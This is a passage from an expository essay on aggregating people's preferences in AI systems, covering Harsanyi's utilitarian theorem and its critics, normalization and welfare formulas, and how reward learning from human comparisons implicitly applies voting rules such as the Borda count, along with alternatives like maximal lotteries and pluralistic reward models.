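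But besides an equal chance of being each person, Harsanyi's observer needs a common scale for their welfare. The father's scale from 0 to 1 was arbitrary, and she can't average his numbers with the boy's until she has judged whether being the boy whose secret gets out is worse than being the father who never learns it. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) finds the same problem in a later version of the theorem, which cannot guarantee equal weights unless the scale of each person's utilities already has a meaning. Equal weights have no meaning until someone fixes the units. Greaves, who defends Harsanyi on other points, agrees that he established at most a weighted form of utilitarianism.

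### Whether the sum measures welfare

Sen and the economist John Weymark accept the mathematics but deny that it supports utilitarianism. According to *Lessons from economics*, "utility" can mean a person's wellbeing or the value of a function that represents the person's preferences, and people make mistakes by confusing the two. Harsanyi's theorem adds up utilities in the second sense. These depend on how people feel about gambles, and Sen and Weymark see no reason to assume that they measure how well people's lives go.

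Suppose we can measure welfare directly, and a cautious person considers 25 units of it exactly as good as a coin toss between 100 units and none. The square root of welfare fits this preference, since the root of 25 is 5, halfway between 0 and 10. If everyone is equally cautious, Harsanyi's formula adds the square roots of their welfare. Two people with 25 units each then have a combined score of 10, the same as one person with 100 units and another with none, although the second pair has twice as much total welfare. Adding the roots gives more importance to gains for people who are badly off. Philosophers call this prioritarianism, a rival to utilitarianism.

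Harsanyi answered that Sen would have policymakers maximize a sum of these utilities while refusing to call them welfare, which seemed to him an elaborate disguise. Greaves thinks Harsanyi missed Sen's point but was right anyway. She argues that before the 1940s, people could say which life was better for someone but probably had no settled meaning for how much better. Similarly, people can agree which of two cube-shaped packages is bigger, but ordinary usage doesn't settle whether "twice as big" refers to the sides, the faces or the volume. Harsanyi was therefore free to propose a precise meaning and ask whether utilitarianism is true on that meaning.

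This reply assumes that there is no independent measure of welfare against which Harsanyi's numbers could be wrong. Someone who thinks that we can measure pleasure directly, for example, will still ask why people's choices between gambles should matter in measuring welfare. But Sen and Weymark's objection does little to help opponents of a single objective. Even if it is right, an AI that satisfies the conditions maximizes a weighted sum of von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, and its designer only needs some other reason to care about that sum.

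A related worry is that people often prefer things that are bad for them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that aggregating the preferences people express may not track their welfare. Greaves avoids this problem by applying the theorem directly to what is better or worse for each person, which need not be what they prefer. The mathematics stays the same, but the AI can no longer learn what is better for people just by asking them what they want.

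### A fair chance

Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, challenged the condition that the AI should satisfy the axioms. Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients, Maria and Tom, who need it equally. Each has a utility of 1 with the kidney and 0 without it. The total is 1 whoever gets the kidney, and the expected total from a coin toss is also 1. A system that maximizes the sum therefore ranks tossing a coin no higher than giving the kidney to Maria. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives Tom a fair chance.

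The independence axiom rules out Diamond's view. It implies that if giving the kidney to Maria is exactly as good as giving it to Tom, then any gamble between the two is as good as either. Programming the system to break ties by lot wouldn't fully answer Diamond's objection. If Maria stood to benefit one percent more than Tom, the system would give her the kidney every time, although many people would still want to toss a coin.

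A common reply, defended by the philosopher John Broome, is to describe the outcomes in more detail. Losing a fair draw may be less bad for Tom than never having had a chance. If the loser of a fair draw, whether Tom or Maria, has a utility of 0.1, the coin toss has a total of 1.1 and the axioms hold. The AI's objective must then take account of how a decision was made as well as its result, and somebody has to decide how much weight to give fairness. The reply also risks making the axioms empty, because a designer with enough freedom to redescribe outcomes could make almost any behavior consistent with them.

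Another response is to let the AI violate the independence axiom, for instance by multiplying the patients' expected utilities. The coin toss then scores 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, while giving the kidney to either patient outright scores 0. The product is still a single objective function, so Diamond's example is a problem for sums more than for single objectives in general. But after Maria wins the toss, giving her the kidney scores 0 again, while another toss scores 0.25. An AI that recalculated at every step would keep tossing the coin until the kidney was unusable, unless its designer made it abide by the first toss.

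### The separateness of persons

Rawls objected on more basic grounds in 1971 that utilitarianism extends to a whole society a way of choosing that makes sense only for one person. Someone who has a painful operation to improve their later health gets both the pain and the benefit. If an AI imposes a loss on one person because others gain more, the person who loses gets nothing in return.

Peitler and Schlag discuss an example by Pearce (2021) in which five kindergarten children face two options. Under x, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies a terrifying death. Under y, those four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth recovers from a fatal illness. Four of the five children prefer x. A utilitarian can easily justify choosing y, since the loss of a life far outweighs an extra toy for each of four children. But if an extra toy is worth a thousandth as much as a life, total welfare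 is higher under x once there are more than a thousand other children. Followers of Rawls hold that no number of toys could justify choosing x.

One reply follows from Harsanyi's premises. In his framework, if someone would accept at most a one-in-a-thousand risk of death to get a benefit, that benefit is worth a thousandth as much to them as their life. Suppose 2,000 adults value a small convenience this much, and a machine can provide it to all of them, but one of them will die, with everyone equally at risk. Each would rather take the one-in-2,000 risk than go without the convenience. If the machine refuses to act, it overrules all 2,000 people, and each could ask on whose behalf it did so.

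The reply is strong when nobody can know who will die, but in the kindergarten everybody knows. The theorem covers both cases because it lets the AI infer how it should value each result from what people would accept in advance. Greaves mentions several philosophers and economists who reject this use of unanimity, some of whom value equality for its own sake. Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve argue that one should decide as one would with full information, and a machine with full information about the 2,000 people would know that one of them is about to die for the others' convenience. Respecting the separateness of persons in this way therefore sometimes means refusing people a gamble that all of them want.

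### People with different beliefs

The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows that when people disagree on them, a Pareto-optimal policy does not keep fixed weights on their utilities, but gives more weight over time to the people whose beliefs better predict what the AI observes.

In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake for them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what color the cake is, but Alice is 90 percent sure that it will be red and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each expects a utility of 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 27. Both prefer the second policy, which is effectively a bet that each expects to win.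 But a robot that sees the cake and then maximizes a fixed weighted sum of their utilities cannot follow that policy. It always splits the cake if the weights are roughly equal, and always gives the whole cake to the same person if they are very unequal.

Critch and Russell prove that if a policy can't be improved for one person without making it worse for another, it must judge each person's prospects by that person's own beliefs and multiply each person's weight by the probability that person gave to what the robot then observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, the weights become 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 27, against 20 for splitting it. When people share the same beliefs, their relative weights never change, and the result reduces to Harsanyi's formula.

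If the robot chooses a complete plan in advance, it still maximizes one quantity, the sum of Alice's expected utility by her beliefs and Bob's by his, each multiplied by its starting weight. But after three independent observations that Alice thought nine times as likely as Bob did, her weight is 729 times his. A machine that served billions of people in this way would gradually stop serving those with mistaken views of the world, including people who never had the chance to learn better. Critch and Russell assume that the owners know the policy and each other's beliefs, and have finished adjusting their beliefs in response to one another. These assumptions might hold for two governments negotiating a treaty, but hardly for humanity. Bob may well also want to renegotiate when he sees that the cake is red.

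The alternative is to deny that an AI must respect every unanimous preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes two men who both want to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning. They agree to fight only because they disagree about who would win, so an adviser need not take their agreement very seriously. An AI could likewise keep fixed weights and rely on its own beliefs, on the assumption that people have authority over their tastes but not over probabilities. If it thought red and green equally likely, it would split the cake, and by their own beliefs Alice and Bob would each lose 7 units of expected utility.

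Critch wrote the paper mainly in the hope of preventing an arms race in which countries build separate military AI systems because a shared one seems a bad deal. The bet makes sharing more attractive at the start, but it gives the loser a stronger motive to break the agreement later, which matters if the owners can walk away.

### Why strengths of preference are not enough

None of these replies specifies what weights a designer should use. Sen's extension of Arrow's theorem implies that a rule can't derive the weights from cardinal utilities either if it must also satisfy the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

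Suppose someone's utilities for x and y are 5 and 3. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, so utilities of 1 and 0, or 500 and 0, would represent the same preferences. The two numbers therefore show only that the person prefers x to y. To describe how strong that preference is, we need a third option, z, so that we can say, for example, that the step from y to x is half as large as the step from z to x. But independence requires the collective ranking of x and y to ignore z. For each pair of options, the rule can use only the order of each person's preferences, and Arrow's theorem applies as before.

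A rule can therefore use strengths of preference only if it takes third options into account or compares people directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes several kinds of comparison, and each permits different formulas.

- Comparing gains, as in "this change helps Maria twice as much as it hurts Tom", is what a sum needs.
- Comparing levels, as in "Maria would be worse off than Tom", is what the maximin rule needs.
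- Comparing each person with a fixed threshold, such as a poverty line, is enough for counting how many people fall below it.

Any one of these makes it possible to satisfy versions of all Arrow's conditions.

### How the scale decides the outcome

Designers who doubt that comparisons of welfare between people are meaningful can instead use a formula to put everyone on the same scale, which is called normalization. The choice of formula can decide the result, as in an example where two people, Lena and Karim, have three options.

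| Option | Lena's utility | Karim's utility | Sum with equal ranges | Sum with equal totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.91 |
| b | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.62 |
| c | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.47 |

If each person's worst option gets 0 and their best gets 1, everyone's range is the same, and b wins. If each person instead divides a total of 1 point among the options, Lena's numbers shrink by a factor of 1.1 and Karim's by 1.9, and a wins. Both methods treat the two people alike. Karim loses influence under equal totals because he uses nearly half his point on c, which cannot win under any positive weights, since both of them prefer b to it.

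Both methods also depend on which options are on the list. Suppose the designer lists a twice. Lena now has to divide her points between two copies of her favorite, so with equal totals the duplication makes a lose to b. Duplicates don't affect equal ranges, but adding a new option can. Suppose the designer adds an option d that is as bad as c for Lena and much worse than a for Karim, with a utility of −1 on his original scale. Nobody would choose d, but it doubles Karim's range, which halves the weight of his preference for b over a, so a wins.

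Peitler and Schlag offer the most direct defense of equal ranges. They require a rule to satisfy the expected utility axioms, respect unanimity and treat people alike. They also let it ignore options that each person finds exactly as good as some gamble among the remaining ones. If there are enough possible options, only two rules qualify, depending on which of Arrow's restrictions one relaxes. One sets each person's range by the options available now, and the other by all the options that could conceivably arise in that setting.

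The two rules choose differently in the kindergarten. With only x and y available, the first rule assigns each of the four healthy children 1 for x and 0 for y, and the sick child the reverse. It therefore chooses x by 4 to 1, so the healthy children get four toys and the sick child dies. Under the second rule, the healthy children's scales also include the possibility of their own deaths, so the extra toy counts for very little and y wins. But the second rule requires someone to decide which outcomes are conceivable. If an AI's list includes eternal torment, the scale of a person who fears it will be so long that their preferences about schools or hospitals will count for almost nothing.

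Another method is to equalize variances, so that everyone's utilities have the same average squared distance from their mean. One extreme option affects the variance less than it affects the range. In the example, Lena's and Karim's variances are already equal, so b wins, but a again wins once d is added. Variance also depends on how many options of each kind there are, so a developer who generates the options can influence this scale too.

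People can also manipulate these scales. If Lena conceals her slight liking for b and reports utilities of 1, 0 and 0, equal ranges produce a tie between a and b. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives a moral objection, taken from Daniel Hausman. Setting everyone's best option to 1 treats a modest person who is content with cheap food as no better off than someone who is satisfied only with caviar. This scaling may be a reasonable way to give people equal influence, but it measures their welfare poorly.

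*Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* suggests combining people's choices instead of their utilities, which requires no common scale. If the tutor averaged the boy's and his father's choices, the tutor would keep the secret half the time and tell the parents half the time. The tutor would never suggest the obvious compromise, urging the boy to talk to an adult, because that is nobody's first choice.

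### Comparing people directly

Some defenders of a single objective think normalization is unnecessary because people can compare different people's gains and losses directly. Parents often judge which child needs something more, and Harsanyi's observer does the same when she imagines living each person's life with that person's tastes. But two observers may imagine the same life differently. A father who imagines being his fifteen-year-old son, for example, may mostly learn how he himself would feel at that age.

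Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, seeks a firmer basis for comparing people's welfare in an idea of the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth. Edgeworth's unit of happiness is the smallest increase a person can notice. If Maria gains twenty such steps and Tom loses five, Maria gains more than Tom loses. The sum then has a unit that doesn't depend on the list of options. But this method requires that one noticeable step matter equally in everyone's life, so a person who can distinguish finer shades of happiness would have a larger claim on the machine's help.

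Many decisions don't need such precision. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, models comparisons between people as an incomplete ranking, in which some comparisons have a clear answer and others have none. In the kindergarten example, y remains the better option unless a toy is worth a quarter of a life. In the tutor's case, urging is best whenever the father's weight is between two thirds and eight sevenths of the boy's. Anyone confident that the two deserve nearly equal weight can therefore recommend urging without knowing the exact ratio. Knowing only that neither deserves more than twice the other's weight is enough to rule out the blunder, but not to choose among silence, urging and telling.

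An objective function still has to give a number in those cases. The designer must then either pick exact weights that the comparisons don't justify or build a system that sometimes has no ranking to act on. This seems to be the weakest point in the argument from Harsanyi's theorem to an actual machine, because the theorem requires definite weights but doesn't show how to find them.

### Sums, products and the worst-off

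Even when utilities share a common scale, people can disagree about the formula for combining them. Suppose a household robot has time for one chore, and a utility of zero means that Lena or Karim is as well off as if the robot had stayed idle.

| Chore | Lena | Karim | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laundry | 10 | 1 | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| Cooking | 6 | 3 | 9 | 18 | 3 |
| Cleaning | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 |

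The sum favors laundry, the product favors cooking and the maximin rule favors cleaning. The product is called Nash welfare, after John Nash, who used it in 1950 as a solution to bargaining problems. It favors balanced gains, because a product is low if either number is low.

Nash welfare also needs no comparison of units. If we multiply all of Karim's numbers by three, the products become 30, 54 and 48, so cooking still wins. Cleaning now has the highest sum, and maximin selects cooking. But Nash welfare depends heavily on the zero point. If Karim would be five units worse off without the robot than we assumed, his gains rise to 6, 8 and 9, the products become 60, 48 and 36, and the robot does the laundry, which mostly benefits Lena. People with a poor alternative to an agreement do worse under it. For a machine that served many countries, the zero point might be what each country could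 achieve alone, and the formula would then favor countries that were already powerful.

Maximin protects people who are badly off but gives no weight to anyone else. It ranks utilities of 4 and 4 above utilities of 1,000 and 3.9. A version called leximin breaks ties between the worst-off by comparing the second-worst-off, and so on upward, but it gives the same ranking here.

Both alternatives also conflict with Harsanyi's conditions. Suppose Lena and Karim can have either a certain utility of 1 each or a coin toss that gives one of them 10 and the other 0. Each expects 5 from the toss, so both prefer it. But the toss always leaves one of them with 0, so a robot that scores final outcomes by the product or the minimum of their utilities rejects the toss.

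A result that Deschamps and Gevers published in 1978 narrows the choice of rule for anyone who can compare both gains and levels of welfare. It assumes versions of Arrow's conditions, equal treatment of people, and that the rule disregards anyone who is indifferent among all the options. It also assumes that the person who will be best off anyway doesn't always get their way. Every rule that meets these requirements is either leximin or a form of utilitarianism that may differ from the simple sum only in how it breaks ties. A designer has a reason to choose the sum if they accept Harsanyi's condition about gambles, and a reason to choose leximin if they think that people's agreement to a risk cannot justify what happens to the person who loses.

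## How reward learning merges conflicting judgments

To train a reward model, a developer chooses a loss, a formula that measures how badly a set of scores fits the raters' comparisons, and then adjusts the scores to make the loss as small as possible. If the raters disagree, the choice of loss also determines how their judgments combine, though developers rarely set out to choose between the sum, the product and the minimum of people's utilities. The standard loss combines the judgments using the Borda count, a voting rule from the eighteenth century.

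### The Borda count inside the standard loss

In 1952, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the statistical model behind the standard loss. When a rater prefers reply y to reply z, the comparison adds log(1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z))) to the loss, where r(y) and r(z) are the replies' scores. That is about 0.13 if y scores two points higher than z, 0.69 if the scores are equal and 2.13 if y scores two points lower.

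Suppose the developer compares every pair of replies equally often, knows exactly what share of raters prefer each reply to each other one, and can give every reply any score at all. At the minimum, a small change in r(y) cannot reduce the loss, so the derivative of the loss with respect to r(y) is zero. Working out the derivative gives this condition for each reply y:

average over z of 1/(1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z))) = average over z of the share of raters who prefer y to z

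The left side is the win rate that the scores predict for y against a randomly chosen reply, counting a reply as tied with itself. The right side is y's actual win rate. Since the left side rises with r(y), a reply with a higher actual win rate must have a higher score. A reply's actual win rate is its Borda count rescaled, since both measure how often raters prefer it to the others. The reward model therefore ranks replies by Borda count. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to a 1929 article on tournaments by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

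For the 23 raters whose majorities formed a cycle, the fitted scores are about 0.12 for C, 0.06 for B and −0.17 for A. C scores highest although 13 of the 23 prefer B to C. The scores imply that 51 percent prefer C to B, but only 43 percent do.

The gap between C and B is tiny, but the reinforcement learning that follows can magnify it. In the idealized case, the trained model produces each reply with a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(k × score). The weaker the developer's penalty for drifting from the original model, the larger k is. If k is 50, training multiplies the ratio of C's probability to B's by about 18.

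The Borda count tends to favor replies that many people find acceptable over replies that some love and others hate. Halpern and colleagues mention a classic criticism that this rewards blandness. This tendency may suit a question about phrasing a condolence letter better than a request for an original poem.

Other losses correspond to other voting rules. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) constructs losses that approximate two of them, the Copeland and Kemeny rules, and tests these losses on synthetic data. The Copeland rule counts how many other options each option beats by a majority, so A, B and C tie with one victory each. The Kemeny rule chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual comparisons, which for the 23 raters is B, C, A. An and colleagues point out that the Bradley-Terry loss always follows the majority on a single pair of replies. It departs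 from the majority only when one set of scores has to fit several pairs at once.

Some developers change the aggregation rule without changing the loss. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems first reduce each pair of replies to a single label by majority vote and discard the size of the majority as noise. Fitting scores to those labels yields the Copeland rule, which would give the three replies identical scores. Seemingly technical decisions about cleaning data and fitting curves can thus determine whether C wins, B wins or all three tie.

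### Counting near-copies

A language model that generates candidate replies often produces the same answer in several wordings. Suppose it adds B′, a paraphrase of B, and raters split evenly between the two. Each version is preferred to A by 11 raters, to C by 13, and to the other version by 11.5 on average, for a total of 35.5 points. C now has 15 points against A and 10 against each version of B, for a total of 35, so B overtakes C although no rater has changed their mind.

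Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that standard reward learning is not, in general, robust to near-duplicate replies, even with accurate data on every pair. Robustness here means that adding a reply very similar to an existing one leaves all the old scores nearly unchanged and gives the two similar replies nearly the same score.

The proposed remedy weights each reply in the loss by the share of the space of possible replies that lies closer to it than to any other candidate. If B and B′ divide B's former weight between them, C leads again. The guarantee assumes that raters value similar replies similarly, and somebody must decide what counts as similar. Under a measure based on vocabulary, two sentences that differ only by the word "not" may count as similar even if they give a patient very different instructions.

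Procaccia and colleagues also ran a small case study. They had language models generate answers to one prompt and judge them in pairs, then trained reward models on the judgments with and without extra near-copies of answers. The near-copies changed the standard model's scores significantly more than the weighted model's. Because language models supplied the judgments, the study supports the mathematics but doesn't measure the size of the effect among human raters.

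### Overruling everybody

The Borda count respects unanimity. If every rater prefers x to y, then x also does at least as well as y against any third reply, so it gets more points. But this guarantee assumes that each reply can have any score. A real reward model has to score replies that no rater has seen, so it calculates scores from features of the text, and changing one score changes others.

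Halpern and colleagues present a 2024 theorem by Luise Ge and others about linear reward models, which multiply each feature by a weight and add the results. Under the Bradley-Terry loss and a broad family of similar losses, the best-fitting linear model for some sets of replies and raters scores reply y above reply x even though every rater prefers x. This can happen even when the raters' own preferences are linear in the same features.

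*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains the cause using an example with only one rater, so every preference is unanimous. Suppose replies have two features, which the rater weights at 0.5 and 1.

| Reply | First feature | Second feature | Rater's value | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
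| c | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The rater ranks the replies a, c, b. If the squares of the learned weights must add up to 1, which limits how large the scores can get, the loss is smallest with weights of about 0.998 and 0.055. These weights rank the replies a, b, c, reversing the rater's order of b and c. Two of the three comparisons involve a, which differs from the others mainly in the first feature, so putting nearly all the weight there reduces the loss most. The comparison between b and c involves a very small difference and has little effect on the total loss.

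Developers don't usually impose such a limit directly, but disagreement among raters has a similar effect. If some raters prefer x to y and others prefer y to x, a large gap between the two scores fits one group's judgments very badly, whichever score is higher. Disputed comparisons therefore keep the weights small, and the model can fit an undisputed comparison poorly as a result.

A more flexible model does not remove the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy show that unanimity can still fail for polynomial reward functions of any fixed degree, with as few as three raters, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, if the size of their parameters is suitably limited. Once the degree or width is fixed, an adversary can design a set of replies on which the model fails, but a larger model might fit that set correctly. The theorems therefore rule out a guarantee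 of unanimity and do not predict how often large reward models contradict a judgment that all raters share.

Thousands of raters rarely agree perfectly on a disputed question. Perfect agreement is more likely when the "voters" are the few principles of a constitution, which is how Hollender and Kraiczy suggest reading their results. Under that reading, a reply could score higher than one that is both more helpful and less toxic.

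Changing either the data or the fitting procedure can make a single score respect unanimous preferences. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that, under suitable assumptions, linear reward models respect unanimity if the differences between the compared replies all have the same size and point equally often in every direction, though the models can still go against majority preferences. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) changes the fitting procedure, using linear programming to find linear scores that respect unanimity and also follow majority preferences wherever these don't form a cycle. The failure to respect unanimity is therefore a reason to repair reward learning and doesn't support the claim that a single objective is impossible.

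### Losing the strength of preferences

A comparison records which reply a rater chose but not how much the choice mattered. In the Bradley-Terry model, a rater with a stronger preference chooses the same reply more consistently. With many answers from one rater, a developer could therefore work out how much that rater prefers one reply to the other, but pooling answers from different raters destroys this information.

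If a fifth of raters choose reply y over reply z 90 percent of the time, and the other four fifths choose y 40 percent of the time, y wins 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 40 = 50 percent of the comparisons. A reward model therefore gives the two replies the same score, as it would if every rater were indifferent. But under the Bradley-Terry formula, the first group's strong preference for y corresponds to a utility gap of 2.20, and the second group's slight preference for z to a gap of 0.41. The average rater therefore gains 0.2 × 2.20 − 0.8 × 0.41, or about 0.12, from getting y instead of z.

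More data of the same kind doesn't help. Procaccia and colleagues prove that even with two raters, two replies and unlimited comparisons, no algorithm given only the pooled results can always recover the raters' average utilities, and the error can be arbitrarily large.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much welfare a training method can lose in this way. It defines the method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any permitted policy could achieve to the average utility the method achieves. A policy here is a model's probability of giving each reply. A distortion of 1 means no welfare is lost, and a distortion of 3 means people might get only a third of the average utility that was possible.

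The bounds depend on β, a parameter for how consistently raters choose. All utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a rater with utility u picks reply y over reply z with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(u(y) − u(z)))). Raters choose at random if β is 0, but if β is very large they almost always pick the reply they prefer, even if they prefer it only slightly.

When each rater makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below (β/2) × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β). Without a penalty for drift, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of that number. The table gives some values.

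| β | Chance of picking a reply worth 1 over a reply worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for RLHF without a drift penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

More consistent raters make the worst case worse because their choices show less about how strongly they prefer one reply to another. If β is 10, a rater with a utility gap of 0.3 already chooses the better reply 95 percent of the time, so someone who cares more than three times as much can choose it only slightly more often.

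The proof of the lower limit uses this fact in an example where a small minority gets a utility of 1 from one special reply and nothing from the rest. Everyone else gets a tiny benefit from every reply except the special one. Gölz and colleagues choose the size of the minority so that every reply wins half its comparisons, although the special reply has a much higher average utility. The data then look like coin tosses, so a method can only guess which reply is special.

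For RLHF in particular, the distortion without a drift penalty can be roughly β or more when β is large, about twice the unavoidable amount. With the penalty, which developers use in practice, it can grow exponentially with β. The example that proves this has three replies:

- The great majority of raters love the first reply, get a little from the second and nothing from the third.
- A tiny minority cares only about the third.
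- Nearly all the comparisons are against the first reply.

The second and third replies both usually lose to the first. But the third can win slightly more of those comparisons than the second, because the minority firmly supports the third while the majority only faintly likes the second. The reward model then scores the third above the second, although the second has a far higher average utility. If the original model almost never produces the first reply, and the penalty prevents it from learning to, training wrongly favors the third reply over the second.

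The example depends on a large mismatch between the distribution of replies that raters compare and the distribution that the model tends to produce. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when these distributions match. If the two replies in each comparison are sampled in a correlated way, the distortion has no upper bound that depends only on β.

These numbers all assume that everyone's utilities lie on the same scale from 0 to 1 and that the same β applies to everyone. This is an interpersonal comparison of utility, so someone who rejects such comparisons has no reason to accept distortion as a measure. For a utilitarian, the results are a serious argument against current training methods, but not against the goal of maximizing average utility.

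### Disagreement, minorities and cycles in the data

How much this matters depends on why raters disagree. If a reply wins 60 percent of its comparisons, every rater may slightly prefer it and sometimes choose the other by mistake, or 60 percent of raters may firmly prefer it while 40 percent firmly prefer the alternative. Averaging is a sensible way to remove mistakes, but in the second case it overrules 40 percent of raters. The usual data include only one comparison per rater, so researchers can't tell how much of the disagreement is error. Halpern and colleagues report that reward modeling has worked well on tasks where evaluators largely agree, but that in many other contexts people's ideas of correct behavior differ with their background and culture.

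Even if the reward model represents a minority accurately, the trained model may not. Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer one reply and 40 percent another, and the original model was equally likely to give either. The reward model's scores for the two replies then differ by log(1.5), and the trained model's odds of giving the majority's reply are 1.5 to the power of k. If k is 1, users get the two replies in the same 60 to 40 ratio. If k is 10, the odds are 58 to 1, and the minority's favorite appears less than 2 percent of the time. Halpern and colleagues call this "preference collapse". It can happen with only two replies and no cycle, so a fairer voting rule for the reward model would not prevent it.

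Cycles cause a different kind of error. The differences between scores around any cycle of replies must add up to zero, since (A − B) + (B − C) + (C − A) = 0. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) consider three replies in a cycle, each beating the next with two thirds of the votes. No set of scores can match those shares, because each score would have to exceed the next by log 2, and the differences would add up to 3 log 2, or about 2.08, instead of zero. For the 23 raters, the corresponding total is 0.98.

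Whether such cycles arise in a reward model depends on how finely it distinguishes replies. If two of the three replies share the only feature it uses, it must score them equally. The cycle disappears, but the model treats a two-to-one preference as a tie. Using more features removes this error but brings back the cycle. Dong and colleagues prove that the loss above the theoretical minimum is the sum of an error from ignoring differences between replies and an error from judgments that no scores can fit. Under mild assumptions, more detailed features lower a bound on the first error and raise a bound on the second.

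They tested this on synthetic data and on three human preference datasets: Jester (jokes), Sushi (kinds of sushi), and MT-Bench (chatbot answers). They represented the items with two existing text encoders and varied the number of dimensions. With more dimensions, the first error fell and the second grew, and the total error was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions.

These experiments show that real judgments don't fit a single score exactly, but not that majorities often form cycles. For example, if 60 percent prefer A to B, 60 percent prefer B to C and 60 percent prefer A to C, the majorities don't form a cycle. But scores that fit the first two figures imply that 69 percent prefer A to C, so no scores fit all three.

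Dong and colleagues also cite a 2025 result by Liu and others that the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of raters grows. Any such result depends on how preferences vary, since single-peaked preferences never produce a majority cycle, however many raters there are. One cycle among thousands of possible replies also does little harm if it involves only replies nobody would want to send.

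### Choosing a policy without scoring replies

One response to cycles is to stop giving each reply a score and instead use a maximal lottery, which assigns each reply a probability. If one reply is drawn from this lottery and another from any other lottery, then on average at least as many raters prefer the first reply as prefer the second.

For the 23 raters, the maximal lottery sends B with probability 7/11, A with probability 3/11 and C with probability 1/11. With these probabilities, it ties on average with always sending any one of the three replies. Against always sending A, for example, the lottery loses by one vote when it draws B and wins by seven when it draws C, but it draws B seven times as often, so the two cancel out. The lottery sends C, the reward model's favorite, least often.

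Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to a whole language model. The developer trains one model to predict which of two replies people prefer, then uses it to train the language model against versions of itself until no rival policy could produce replies that people prefer to the model's own more than half the time. The developer can penalize drift here too.

This method achieves the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee (2.53 when β is 5), regardless of the original model, the drift limit and how the developer selects replies for comparison. The proof relies mainly on the trained policy winning at least half its comparisons against every permitted rival, including the policy with the highest average utility. A policy cannot win half its comparisons against a rival whose average utility is too far above its own, because each rater's chance of choosing a reply depends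 on the utilities and cannot exceed 1. Gölz and colleagues turn this into a precise limit by enclosing the curve of choice probabilities between two straight lines.

Nash learning produces a single policy without a single objective function for replies, because how well a reply does depends on what it competes against. Training still maximizes one number, the policy's win rate against its toughest rival, and a defender of single objectives could point to this. But that number measures the whole policy and can't be used to rank individual replies.

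The method does little for minorities. If one reply beats every other by a majority, the maximal lottery always picks it, so in the 60 to 40 case the minority's favorite never appears unless a drift penalty keeps some of the original variety. Near-copies also remain a problem because, according to Halpern and colleagues, they can change the result, although exact duplicates have no effect.

### Keeping several scores

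Another approach is to train several reward models that can rank the same outputs differently. Halpern and colleagues summarize one version from the 2025 paper *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, which shares some authors with the survey. The developer fits a small set of reward models and gives each a weight, so that the weighted share of models that score y above z matches the share of raters who prefer y. If 40 percent of raters prefer z, models with 40 percent of the weight should score z higher. The developer doesn't need to sort the raters into groups first.

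Each reward model in the set is a scalar objective and can train its own policy, but the set as a whole has no single objective. A company can then show users several answers, write a statement that combines them, let users choose the policy closest to their views, or have the system pick a policy at random for each conversation. Picking at random amounts to a single randomized policy, which in the 60 to 40 case would give the minority's favorite answer 40 percent of the time.

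Reward models can match the percentages without representing the actual raters. Four models could reproduce every majority among the 23 raters if they ranked the replies A > B > C (weight 8/23), C > B > A (6/23), B > C > A (5/23) and C > A > B (4/23). But nine raters like B best, and only the model with weight 5/23 ranks it first. A system that picked a model at random according to these weights would send B little more than half as often as one that picked a rater at random. Comparisons pooled from many people aren't enough to determine which set of models is right.

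Developers can instead sort raters by demographics or by patterns in their answers, then train a separate reward model for each group. This gives several objectives and, if each group has its own system, several policies. Developers can also estimate a reward function for each user from a few of their answers by assuming that people's preferences are combinations of a small number of shared components. Halpern and colleagues warn that this personalization may narrow what people read and reinforce the views they already hold.

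When an action affects several groups, as in the case of the boy and his father, the developer still has to combine the separate scores, but can do so openly. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) start from separate estimates of each person's utilities, which they assume to be linear in a fixed set of features. They summarize everything a model does in one list of numbers, called its impact. Each person's welfare is then a sum of those numbers, weighted by that person's preferences.

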